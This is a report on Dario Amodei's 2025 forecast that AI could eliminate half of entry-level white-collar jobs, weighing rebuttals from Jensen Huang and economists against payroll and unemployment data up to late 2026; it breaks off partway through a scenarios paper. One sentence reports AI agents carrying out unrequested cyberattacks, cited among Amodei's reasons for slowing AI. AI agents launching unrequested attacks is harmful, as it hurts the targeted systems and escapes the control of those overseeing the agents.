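# Dario Amodei's 2025 warning about entry-level white-collar jobs, and the responses to it

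## What Amodei predicted and why

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Executives, economists and politicians have argued about the warning ever since. The period he named runs to May 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

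Amodei oversaw research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he left with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, to start Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic sells access to its Claude AI models, mainly to employers. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that businesses supplied about 80 percent of its revenue in late 2025. Amodei is therefore warning about a product he sells to the people who would use it to replace staff. He gets an early view of what the models can do, but his warning also advertises them, and some critics accuse him of hype.

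### The Axios interview

Axios published the forecast on 28 May 2025 in its *Behind the Curtain* column, under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". The Axios writers chose the word "bloodbath". They also wrote the widely repeated sentence saying that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. That sentence is a paraphrase of what Amodei told them rather than a direct quotation, and neither he nor the writers attached a probability to the forecast. The column lists technology, finance, law and consulting as the fields at risk, along with "other white-collar professions".

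Of Amodei's statements quoted directly in the column, the closest to the unemployment figure describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year, the budget is balanced, and "20% of people don't have jobs". The column calls this "one very possible scenario". Taken literally, it differs from a 20 percent unemployment rate, which is measured only among people who are working or looking for work.

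He also did not define an entry-level white-collar job. The term most naturally means a first professional or office job, such as junior analyst, paralegal or junior programmer. Official statistics have no such category, and without an agreed total it is hard to tell when half of these jobs have gone.

Others were saying similar things. Steve Bannon, a senior official in Donald Trump's first administration, told Axios that administrative, managerial and tech jobs for people under 30 were "going to be eviscerated", and expected this to be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Aneesh Raman, chief economic opportunity officer at LinkedIn, had written that month that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". His examples included junior software developers, paralegals and first-year law associates. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said in January 2025 that his company would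 probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. Axios also reported that other AI executives had privately told its writers they shared Amodei's concern, though readers cannot verify this.

### How the jobs would go

Amodei explained some of his reasoning to Axios, some to CNN the next day, and most of it in a long essay the following January.

Amodei's argument starts with AI's growing ability. "AI is starting to get better than humans at almost all intellectual tasks," he told CNN, as Duffy reported. Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview* lists the entry-level skills he had in mind: summarizing a document, turning a set of sources into a report, and writing computer code. He said AI was about as good at these as "a smart college student". Firms hire first-year analysts to do much the same work, which explains why the forecast concerns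 beginners. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei adds that models tend to progress from lower levels of ability to higher ones. In programming they had gone from mediocre to strong to very strong, and he saw office work in general starting on the same path.

Whether a capable model removes a job depends a good deal on how companies use it. They can use it for augmentation, where AI helps a person do a task, or for automation, where AI does the task in the person's place. According to Maruf, Amodei put the split in May 2025 at 60 percent augmentation and 40 percent automation, with the gap closing quickly. Amodei told Axios that the move toward automation would take "as little as a couple of years or less".

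The next step is employers' response, which Axios describes in its own words and credits to "Amodei and others". Business leaders notice, almost overnight, how much they could save. They stop opening new posts, stop refilling vacant ones, and then replace existing staff with agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole pieces of work on their own. If this order is right, the first people displaced are graduates whom nobody hires, and they would not appear in a count of layoffs.

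Axios offered little evidence that this had begun. The column lists job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, but it quotes a statement that mentions AI only for CrowdStrike. The writers disclose a more telling example from Axios itself, where managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could get approval to fill it.

Amodei's argument depends most on its last step, the claim that all this happens faster than workers can adjust. He admits that the historical record counts against him. He writes that about 250 years ago, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms. Machines took over nearly all of that work, and people moved to factories and later to offices while wages rose. He accepts that there is no fixed amount of work, or "lump of labor", for machines to use up.

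He also accepts that machines can do most of a job and leave the worker better off. His reason is the Jevons paradox, the observation that making something cheaper to use can raise the total amount used. The British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that people burned more coal as steam engines grew more efficient. Similarly, if a machine does 90 percent of a job, a worker can spend the whole day on the remaining 10 percent and produce ten times as much. If the machine does 99 percent, the worker can produce a hundred times as much.

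This protects employment only if customers want the extra output and some of the work is still left for people. If each worker produces ten times as much but sales rise only fivefold, half the workers are enough. The second condition fails once AI does 100 percent of the work.

Amodei writes that he "would bet pretty strongly against" AI following the path of farm machinery, partly because AI is advancing so quickly. In two years, by his account, models had gone from barely finishing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He says this speed makes the transition unusually painful but does not by itself stop the labor market from recovering.

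His argument relies more on the range of work AI can do. A junior banker whose job disappeared could once have tried consulting or law, which require similar general abilities, but AI is arriving in all three fields at once. He expects AI also to be good at the new jobs that would normally replace old ones, which is why he calls it "a general labor substitute for humans". He fears that its effect on people will depend on their general ability rather than their trade, making retraining less helpful, and that those with the least ability could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". The gaps in AI's abilities that might leave work for people keep closing, often within months, because AI companies look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one on them.

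The forecast is probably most open to doubt where it calls AI a "general labor substitute". If people still do a wide range of work better than AI, rapid change brings some bad years and then a familiar kind of recovery. The farming precedent no longer applies if very little such work remains, because displaced workers have no equivalent of the factory jobs that farm workers moved into. In January 2026 this was a projection from the models' rate of improvement, and Amodei agreed in the same essay that AI was likely not displacing jobs yet.

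Amodei answers several objections himself. He grants that many companies will be slow to adopt AI, but his one-to-five-year range already includes the time they need to put it to use. He suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would exist in much less than five years. He also thinks start-ups with few employees may undercut the firms that wait. He doubts that manual work will stay safe for long, because he expects AI to speed up robotics, but he is less certain about work that people want a human to do.

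The hardest objection to answer comes from comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. Amodei answers that when AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even tiny costs of trading with that person could wipe out the gain, and that human wages may be very low even where people still have something to offer. But people earning very low wages are still employed, so workers could fare about as badly as he fears while the unemployment rate stayed well under 20 percent.

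Amodei's concern about income is tied to a concern about democracy, which he told Axios rests on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". Governments and the rich need ordinary people to work, which gives ordinary people some power over them. If AI does the work, ordinary people lose that power, and a small group with enormous wealth could steer policy. "Inequality becomes scary," he said. In the January essay, he repeats the argument and adds that he worries this has already started. The political danger depends on people permanently losing their economic importance, so a short recession, however deep, would not cause it.

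### What the unemployment figure would require

Neither Amodei nor Axios explained how losing half of entry-level jobs would produce 10 to 20 percent unemployment, and the calculation that follows is not theirs. It assumes a US labor force of about 170 million and an unemployment rate of 4.2 percent, roughly the figures when he spoke, or about 7 million unemployed people. It also assumes that all the extra unemployment comes from entry-level white-collar jobs, that exactly half of those jobs disappear, and that nobody who loses one finds other work.

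| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase | Entry-level white-collar jobs there would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 17 million | about 10 million | about 20 million |
| 20 percent | 34 million | about 27 million | about 54 million |

Knowledge work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) accounts for about 100 million jobs. Twenty million entry-level jobs would be a fifth of that, which is conceivable. Fifty-four million would be more than half, too many to be entry-level in any ordinary sense. The bottom of Amodei's range is roughly consistent with his claim about entry-level jobs, provided that almost none of the displaced workers find other work. The top would require heavy losses among experienced staff or outside office work.

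The calculation leaves out effects that could move the unemployment rate in either direction. The rate doesn't count people who give up looking for work, so if 3 million of the 10 million did so, it would be about 8.4 percent instead of 10. Some of the displaced would surely take other jobs, perhaps worse ones, which would lower it further. But people who lose their pay also spend less, and shops and restaurants would cut staff as a result, raising unemployment. Such a fall in demand is the most likely way to get from the first row of the table to the second, but Amodei has not made that argument in his published account of the forecast.

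Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine, published a comparison in which losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn, the constant turnover in which some jobs end and others begin. The comparison gives a sense of scale and shows that the American economy routinely copes with large numbers of people leaving jobs. But most people caught up in churn find another job, and Amodei claims that this time they would not. The comparison doesn't settle that disagreement.

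### What he has said since

Amodei repeated the forecast on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in November 2025. According to CBS News' written summary, he expects that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and cause a spike in unemployment. The time frame is now "within the next five years", and the summary gives no percentage for the spike. His quoted words are milder. He said that without intervention, it was hard to imagine there would not be "some significant job impact".

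In his January 2026 essay, Amodei states the forecast himself, writing that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" within one to five years. Elsewhere in the essay he writes of half the jobs being "disrupted", and in a footnote he gives his view that AI "will disrupt" them. This version is easier to fulfil because a disrupted job may still exist, although "will" is stronger than "could". The essay also gives 10 to 20 percent as a possible annual growth rate for the economy, but its discussion of jobs does not mention 10 to 20 percent unemployment.

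In May 2026, Amodei seemed to change his position. At a press briefing about financial services in New York with Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he said that if you automate 90 percent of a job, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, took this as a new and more comfortable story, and suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind because of evidence or found the old framing too politically damaging. The January essay counts against both explanations. In it, Amodei had already described the same 90 percent, tenfold gain and paradox as the normal course of events, which AI would probably break. In New York, he also said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining a system this way could bring "this big disruption", so the change was mostly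 one of emphasis.

A month later, Amodei returned to emphasizing job loss in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He sees a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone does, and says this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI copies human thinking so broadly. He adds in a note that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons mechanism. The essay gives no figure for jobs and no deadline. In one respect it goes further than the 2025 Axios interview, which described a sudden shock, by treating lasting displacement as a real possibility. Amodei also rejects the label "prophet of doom", saying he speaks up to give governments and companies time to adapt.

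By autumn he was arguing for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks and refers readers to Anthropic's economic scenarios, which are the subject of *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). But he gives two other reasons for changing his mind: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

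The old forecast kept circulating. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026), published on 3 November 2026, repeated the figure of half and the window of one to five years, but its headline omits "entry-level", which makes the claim far larger. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) followed on 25 November. Neither headline is good evidence of a new prediction. Treating "within five years" as one would move the deadline to late 2031, and a forecast can never be proved wrong if its deadline moves with each retelling. The forecast should still be judged by its original window, which closes in May 2030.

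In May 2025 Amodei told Axios, "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," and spoke only of steering it. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported him saying that the risk to jobs may limit how fast the United States deploys AI, though he opposed a pause by the American industry alone. A Chinese report of the same day, 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), has him saying that deployment may need to slow down for this reason, and that the industry should consider a worldwide pause in development if others' compliance could be verified. He has not withdrawn the forecast he gave Axios in 2025, but he now counts the risk to jobs among the reasons to slow down.

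## Why Jensen Huang and many economists disagree

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. Asked about Amodei's forecast at the VivaTech trade show in Paris on 11 June 2025, two weeks after the Axios interview, he said he "pretty much" disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Huang as saying Amodei believes that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang expected every job to change, some to become obsolete and many new ones to appear, because "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people".

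Amodei had warned about half of entry-level office jobs, not everyone's job. Huang again attacked an exaggerated version of the claim in July 2026, when he told Axios (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" that AI would destroy "half of the American jobs". That would be about 80 million jobs, several times any plausible count of half the entry-level office jobs.

An Anthropic spokesperson responded to the Paris remarks by saying that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, that he wanted a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic, and that he stood by his concern about entry-level jobs. Amodei himself responded on the *Big Technology* podcast on 30 July. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him calling the idea that he wants to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard".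 Nvidia then accused him of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", meaning rules that protect established companies from freely available models.

Nvidia and Anthropic were already at odds over chip exports. Thubron, in *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*, recalls that Anthropic had argued for tighter controls on advanced chips going to China, a market Nvidia wants. The quarrel was still going in autumn 2026, when Huang pressed Amodei at the White House about his warnings (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*).

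### Huang's economic case

Huang accepts that Amodei would be right if people had no new ideas and today's work were all that humanity would ever need, because higher productivity would then mean fewer workers (Axios, *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*, 2025). He told CNN the same week that job losses would follow if "the world runs out of ideas". As evidence that it won't, he cites the past 300 years, in which productivity and employment have risen together (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*, 2025).

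When each worker produces more, a company can keep its output the same and cut staff, or it can use the spare time for projects it previously lacked the resources to do. The argument is that a company with many such projects will pursue them, grow, and eventually hire. Huang thinks nearly every company is in this position.

In 2026 Huang added a distinction between a job's tasks and its purpose. He argues that AI takes over a software engineer's task of writing code, but not the purpose of the job, which is to solve problems. He also rejects the assumption that the world needs a fixed amount of code, say a billion lines a day. "We need a trillion lines of code written," he said (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*).

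Huang's favorite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But the number of practicing radiologists in the United States rose by about 12 percent between 2010 and 2022, according to research cited in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Huang says hospitals had a backlog of patients, so faster work on scans let them admit more people, which meant they needed more staff.

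Under Huang's argument, as under the Jevons paradox, employment holds up only if demand grows at least as fast as output per worker. In his example, the amount of code grows from a billion lines to a trillion, a thousandfold increase. If AI also lets each engineer produce a thousand times as much, the same number of engineers can write all of it, and if AI raises their output further, fewer engineers will be enough.

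Radiology is weaker evidence than it looks. The 12 percent increase works out to about 1 percent a year, over a period that starts six years before Hinton spoke and ends before the current generation of AI was in wide use. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. A first-year analyst who mostly summarizes documents would have far fewer other duties left if AI took over that task.

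The new work also has to require people. Axios reported that Huang and Amodei both expect AI smarter than humans soon. If that happens, the world could have endless ideas and machines could still do much of the work of carrying them out. Three centuries of rising employment can't settle this, because earlier machines took over old jobs but could not learn the new ones.

Anthropic itself is a small test case. In a Bloomberg interview, transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that AI wrote all or almost all of the company's code and still made its engineers more productive, much as Huang would predict. But he was beginning to see people whom it might not make more productive, where it was better to let the AI "just do the thing". Demand was strong for engineers who also talk to customers, but he said not every programmer can move into that role. Anthropic's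 revenue had more than tripled in one quarter, so it had far more new work to offer than an ordinary employer. If matching people to new jobs is difficult there, it will probably be harder at a bank or law firm growing at 3 percent a year.

Amodei does not reject Huang's mechanism. He said in the same interview that customers can either do the same work with fewer people or do more with the people they have, and that Anthropic encourages the second. He doubts whether people can find the new places "fast enough".

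### Whether the warning does harm

Huang also argues that the warning is damaging even if it is well meant. He said in spring 2026 that if frightened graduates avoid software engineering and the country turns out to need more engineers than ever, "that's hurtful". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September he extended the point to young people who might skip college.

This is a real harm, since students choose a field years before they work in it, but only if the forecast is wrong. If it is right, Huang's reassurance would send students toward jobs that will not exist. He has also given the kind of career advice he now objects to. Thubron notes that in 2024 Huang said more than once that AI would make programming skills matter less, and that children should concentrate on fields such as biology, education, manufacturing or farming.

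### Other executives

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected AI to wipe out whole categories of jobs. In May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong" and that he had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone by then. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports this alongside a speech the same week by Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, who saw "a real possibility" that AI would displace labor on a very large scale. Altman's evidence is only that the losses had not come as soon as he expected. That counts against the fast end of Amodei's range, but four of the five years remained.

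Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, is skeptical when companies blame layoffs on AI. She told Axios that AI is expensive and that cutting staff helps pay for it, which makes AI a convenient explanation for any job cuts. Meta, for example, laid off nearly 8,000 people after projecting at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for the year. If she is right, a company may cut jobs to pay for AI without having AI that can do the work, so announced layoffs would be poor evidence of what the models can do.

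Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase points to the economy's record of replacing lost jobs. "The capitalist society is very good at recreating jobs," he said alongside Amodei in May 2026, as Lichtenberg reported, though he conceded that new jobs do not always help a town that loses its factory.

Some executives agree with Amodei or go further. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had made the same prediction and expected it to come true in about 18 months.

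### The question of motives

Critics called the warning marketing from the start. CNN (2025) described Amodei as "also a salesman" two days after the Axios interview, and Huang said in September 2026 that AI leaders who spread doomsday stories "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). The charge has some force, because Anthropic sells AI that can do a junior analyst's work, and by October 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Deep Ganguli, who leads the company's research on Claude's effect on the labor market, admitted to "a real tension" in remarks quoted by Hvylya. Amodei answers that people clip three seconds of doom from interviews in which he also proposes remedies, and that he gives warning so that companies and governments can prepare. One of those remedies is a tax on AI companies, which he would be unlikely to propose if he only wanted sales. Huang has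 an interest in optimism, since Nvidia sells more chips if AI spreads quickly and governments restrict it little. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026) that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Nvidia also supplies and backs Anthropic, so it gains from Anthropic's growth as well. Both men may well believe what they say, although they profit when employers buy more AI.

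### What economists object to

Many economists expect a far smaller effect than Amodei does. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to rise by around half a percentage point while workers adjust. It also notes that US unemployment has stayed above 10 percent for an extended period only once, in the Great Depression.

Those who disagree most often cite history. In August 2025, Goldman Sachs wrote that predictions of technology reducing the need for workers have "a long history but a poor track record". The bank still expects many people to lose their jobs. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated in 2026 that AI could displace about 15 million Americans, or 9 percent of the workforce, over a decade.

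A rough calculation, which is not Goldman's, shows how so much displacement could produce so little unemployment. Fifteen million people over ten years is 1.5 million a year. If each takes seven months to find another job, nearly 900,000 are out of work at any one time, about half a percent of a labor force of 170 million. If none of the 15 million ever found another job, the unemployment rate would rise about 9 points, to around 13 percent, which is within Amodei's range. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly displaced people find work, and Amodei replies that AI will be moving into the neighboring occupations at the same time.

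Anton Korinek, an economist who shares Amodei's concern, told Transformer that intelligent machines could also learn any newly invented jobs more efficiently than people, leaving "nothing to switch to". That would break the historical pattern of workers moving into new kinds of jobs, but only if AI becomes that general.

Another objection is that companies adopt technology slowly. Electricity took decades to change the economy because businesses had to redesign their buildings and routines around it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over, or even heavily assist with, only around 5 percent of jobs in the next decade. That already looks low as an estimate of what AI can do, but it may prove more accurate as a forecast of how much employers will use it.

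Researchers writing for Brookings distinguish between what is technically feasible and what is worth paying for. They cite a 2023 estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19 percent of US workers. An employer will automate those tasks only where the system, including the expense of fitting it to the job, costs less than the worker. In May 2026, Uber's chief operating officer said that AI costs were getting "harder to justify".

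Amodei's one-to-five-year range already allows for some delay, but his knowledge of AI models gives him less of an advantage in judging whether companies will need longer.

Economists also treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and AI may do only some of them. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, discusses Amodei's remark about automating 90 percent of a job. A lawyer freed from reviewing routine documents can spend longer on a client's aims and strategy, and if the service gets cheaper, more people may buy it. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) similarly argue that AI will change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, though they find it very hard to predict which occupations will do well.

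This argument is good for lawyers in general but weaker for beginners, who spend much of their time on routine document review and have not yet learned to make judgments about strategy. Lichtenberg argues that partners at law firms could gain from growing demand while first-year associates lose their work. A profession could therefore grow while its entry-level jobs shrank, and Amodei could be right about those jobs even if unemployment never reached the figure he gave.

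Amodei's scenario of rapid growth with high unemployment is also hard to accept, because unemployment normally rises when the economy shrinks. He repeated it in June 2026, telling ABC News that AI could bring growth of 5 to 10 percent a year with unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026).

Economic growth of 10 percent a year and 20 percent unemployment could occur together, but only with an extraordinary rise in productivity. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year for five years while unemployment rose from 4 to 20 percent of an unchanged labor force, output would be 61 percent higher with about a sixth fewer workers. Output per worker would have to rise by roughly 14 percent a year, compared with the usual American rate of about 2 percent. With a fifth of the labor force earning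 no wages, much of the demand for that output would have to come from investment, government or the owners of capital.

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to doubt growth that fast. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but remarkably slowly, because production depends on its "weak links". If a product takes ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, output can rise tenfold and no further until someone speeds up the tenth. Amodei accepts this principle and cited its computing equivalent, Amdahl's law, in May 2026. His forecast depends on AI soon reaching most of the remaining steps. As long as it doesn't, growth stays lower and people still have work to do.

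Economists who argue from comparative advantage think people could keep working even if AI became better at everything. Despite its title, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (Noahpinion), says only that well-paid work for people is possible however good AI gets. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to another writer's version of the argument, accepts that people may stay employed but expects them to be worse off, through lower wages, fewer routes into a career and a larger share of income going to owners.

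Some officials and economists think the historical comparison may not hold for AI. As chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell said in the winter of 2025–26 that earlier technologies had destroyed some jobs and created enough others, but added, "This may be different." Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objects to forecasts that treat AI as a single shock like electricity, because AI keeps improving and "we don't know where the ceiling is".

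None of this supports Amodei's dates. Tawil, in a Carnegie Endowment guide to the debate, puts Amodei and Korinek among "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. That is about twice as long as Amodei gave for half of the entry-level jobs to disappear.

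## What job data and Anthropic's economists have found

US unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026, according to official figures in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Eighteen months into the five years covered by Amodei's warning, the rate was slightly lower than in May 2025, when he gave it and unemployment was about 4.2 percent. If AI has begun to displace people, the effect is too small to move the national rate, so economists have looked for it among young people in the jobs AI does best.

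### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that displacement has begun is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning the share of tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. Software development and customer service, for example, are highly exposed.

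From late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 percent. Employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent. In less exposed jobs, such as nursing aide, young workers did about as well as older ones.

People usually quote a larger figure from the study, a 16 percent "relative" decline. It compares young workers in the most exposed occupations with those in the least exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. If a firm starts with 100 young workers in each group and the least exposed group grows to 110, a 16 percent relative decline leaves the most exposed group at about 92. That group has lost about eight jobs and has not added the ten it would have gained by growing at the same rate.

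Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of people's requests to Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly automates work from those where it mostly augments it. Young people's employment fell in the first group and grew in the second. Trends in annual pay differed little by age or exposure to AI. The fall in young people's employment fits Amodei's account, in which employers first stop hiring beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that causes other than AI may explain part of the pattern.

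The gap has since grown. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) put it at 19 percent in August 2026, but still found no general loss of jobs. That figure is well below the half that Amodei warned about, and much of it is job growth that didn't happen.

### Other explanations

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. Iscenko and Millet (2026), economists at Google, point out that rates rose sharply at about the time young workers' prospects worsened. They found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but Brookings notes in a review of the research that the decline began in 2022, before the public could use ChatGPT.

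Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. Their comparison within firms supports their argument, because a firm that cuts all its staff equally when borrowing gets expensive would show no gap. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a firm short of money might cancel its software projects and cut the junior programmers working on them while keeping its warehouse staff.

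ChatGPT can't have caused a fall in job postings that started before its release, but the 2022 rise in interest rates becomes a less convincing explanation each year the gap keeps widening. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026).

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young college graduates to remote work. Managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance, so firms with scattered teams may prefer experienced people. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, and The Daily Upside reports that remote work accounts for 64 percent of the increase. That leaves about 0.2 percentage points for AI and all other causes. However, the Canaries result also holds in occupations that people can't do remotely.

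The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives a simpler explanation, that employers everywhere are hiring less and workers are staying in their jobs. It adds that the information sector, which many people consider highly exposed to AI, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. The general slowdown in hiring may well be why graduates overall are struggling, but it doesn't explain why young people in exposed jobs have done worse than young people in other jobs at the same firm.

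None of these explanations obviously explains why young workers lost ground where AI automates work and gained where it augments it. That pattern is probably the best evidence that AI is part of the cause. According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Nobody has shown how much of the gap AI accounts for.

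### Why unemployment has not followed

Anthropic's economists have looked mainly at unemployment, because someone who is unemployed wants a job and hasn't found one, whereas a fall in one occupation's hiring may only mean that people are working elsewhere. Earlier in 2026 they compared workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs with workers whose jobs had no measurable exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT. They estimated that their method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

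Anthropic's economists found tentative evidence that hiring of young workers had slowed. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in occupations exposed to AI was 14 percent lower, on average, than in 2022. This result was only just statistically significant, and older workers saw no similar drop.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated the analysis in a July 2026 essay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that McCrory still found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, although hiring of young workers into those jobs had softened over the past year. McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged", since no occupation on the Labor Department's list has Claude handling every task. He wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably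 over the following year.

McCrory works for Amodei, and his findings make Amodei's best-known forecast look less urgent, which is some reason to trust them. But the findings also suit Anthropic, which sells AI to employers and would rather not be blamed for layoffs.

Hiring can fall without unemployment rising among exposed workers because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job. Suppose a law firm that normally hires ten paralegals a year hires six. It has dismissed nobody, so no paralegal has become unemployed. The four people it turned away have never been paralegals. If they keep looking for work, they add to the national unemployment rate but not to the rate for paralegals. If they work in a café, go back to college or give up looking, they add to neither.

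Unemployment among recent graduates, whom the New York Fed defines as 22- to 27-year-olds with at least a bachelor's degree, was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. But 42.5 percent of recent graduates with jobs were in work that doesn't usually require a degree, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). That share, which would include graduates working in a café, had edged up while unemployment fell. The New York Fed cautions that such jobs aren't always badly paid or unskilled.

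The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 7.1 million people were unemployed, and another 6 million wanted a job but had not looked for one in the past four weeks or were not available to take one. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) added such people to the count for graduates aged 22 to 25. This raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026 than in earlier summers.

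The rest of the national data doesn't look like the start of a collapse in office work. Professional and business services, which include law and consulting, added 70,000 jobs in October and 269,000 over a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unemployment among people over 25 with a degree was 2.6 percent. In November, the economy lost 6,000 jobs, and the unemployment rate fell partly because the labor force shrank by 178,000. But the Bureau treats a monthly change in jobs as statistically significant only above about 122,000, so the November loss is indistinguishable from no change.

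### What 10 percent unemployment would take

In September 2026, Anthropic's research institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models what AI might do to the US economy by 2030 in three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme. The team includes McCrory; Korinek, who shares Amodei's concern; and Jones, whose work on weak links gives a reason to doubt very fast growth.

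The model splits workers into two groups. About 62 percent do knowledge work, and AI can take over some of their tasks. AI affects the rest, such as electricians and construction workers, only indirectly. Unemployment in the model rises in four steps.

First, AI takes on more of the work. How much depends on the share of tasks it can do and how often people use it for them. The paper puts these at 14 percent and 10 percent in mid-2026, so people were using AI for about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. In the extreme scenario, the shares reach 50 and 60 percent by 2030, and AI is involved in 30 percent of all work, about half of what knowledge workers do now.

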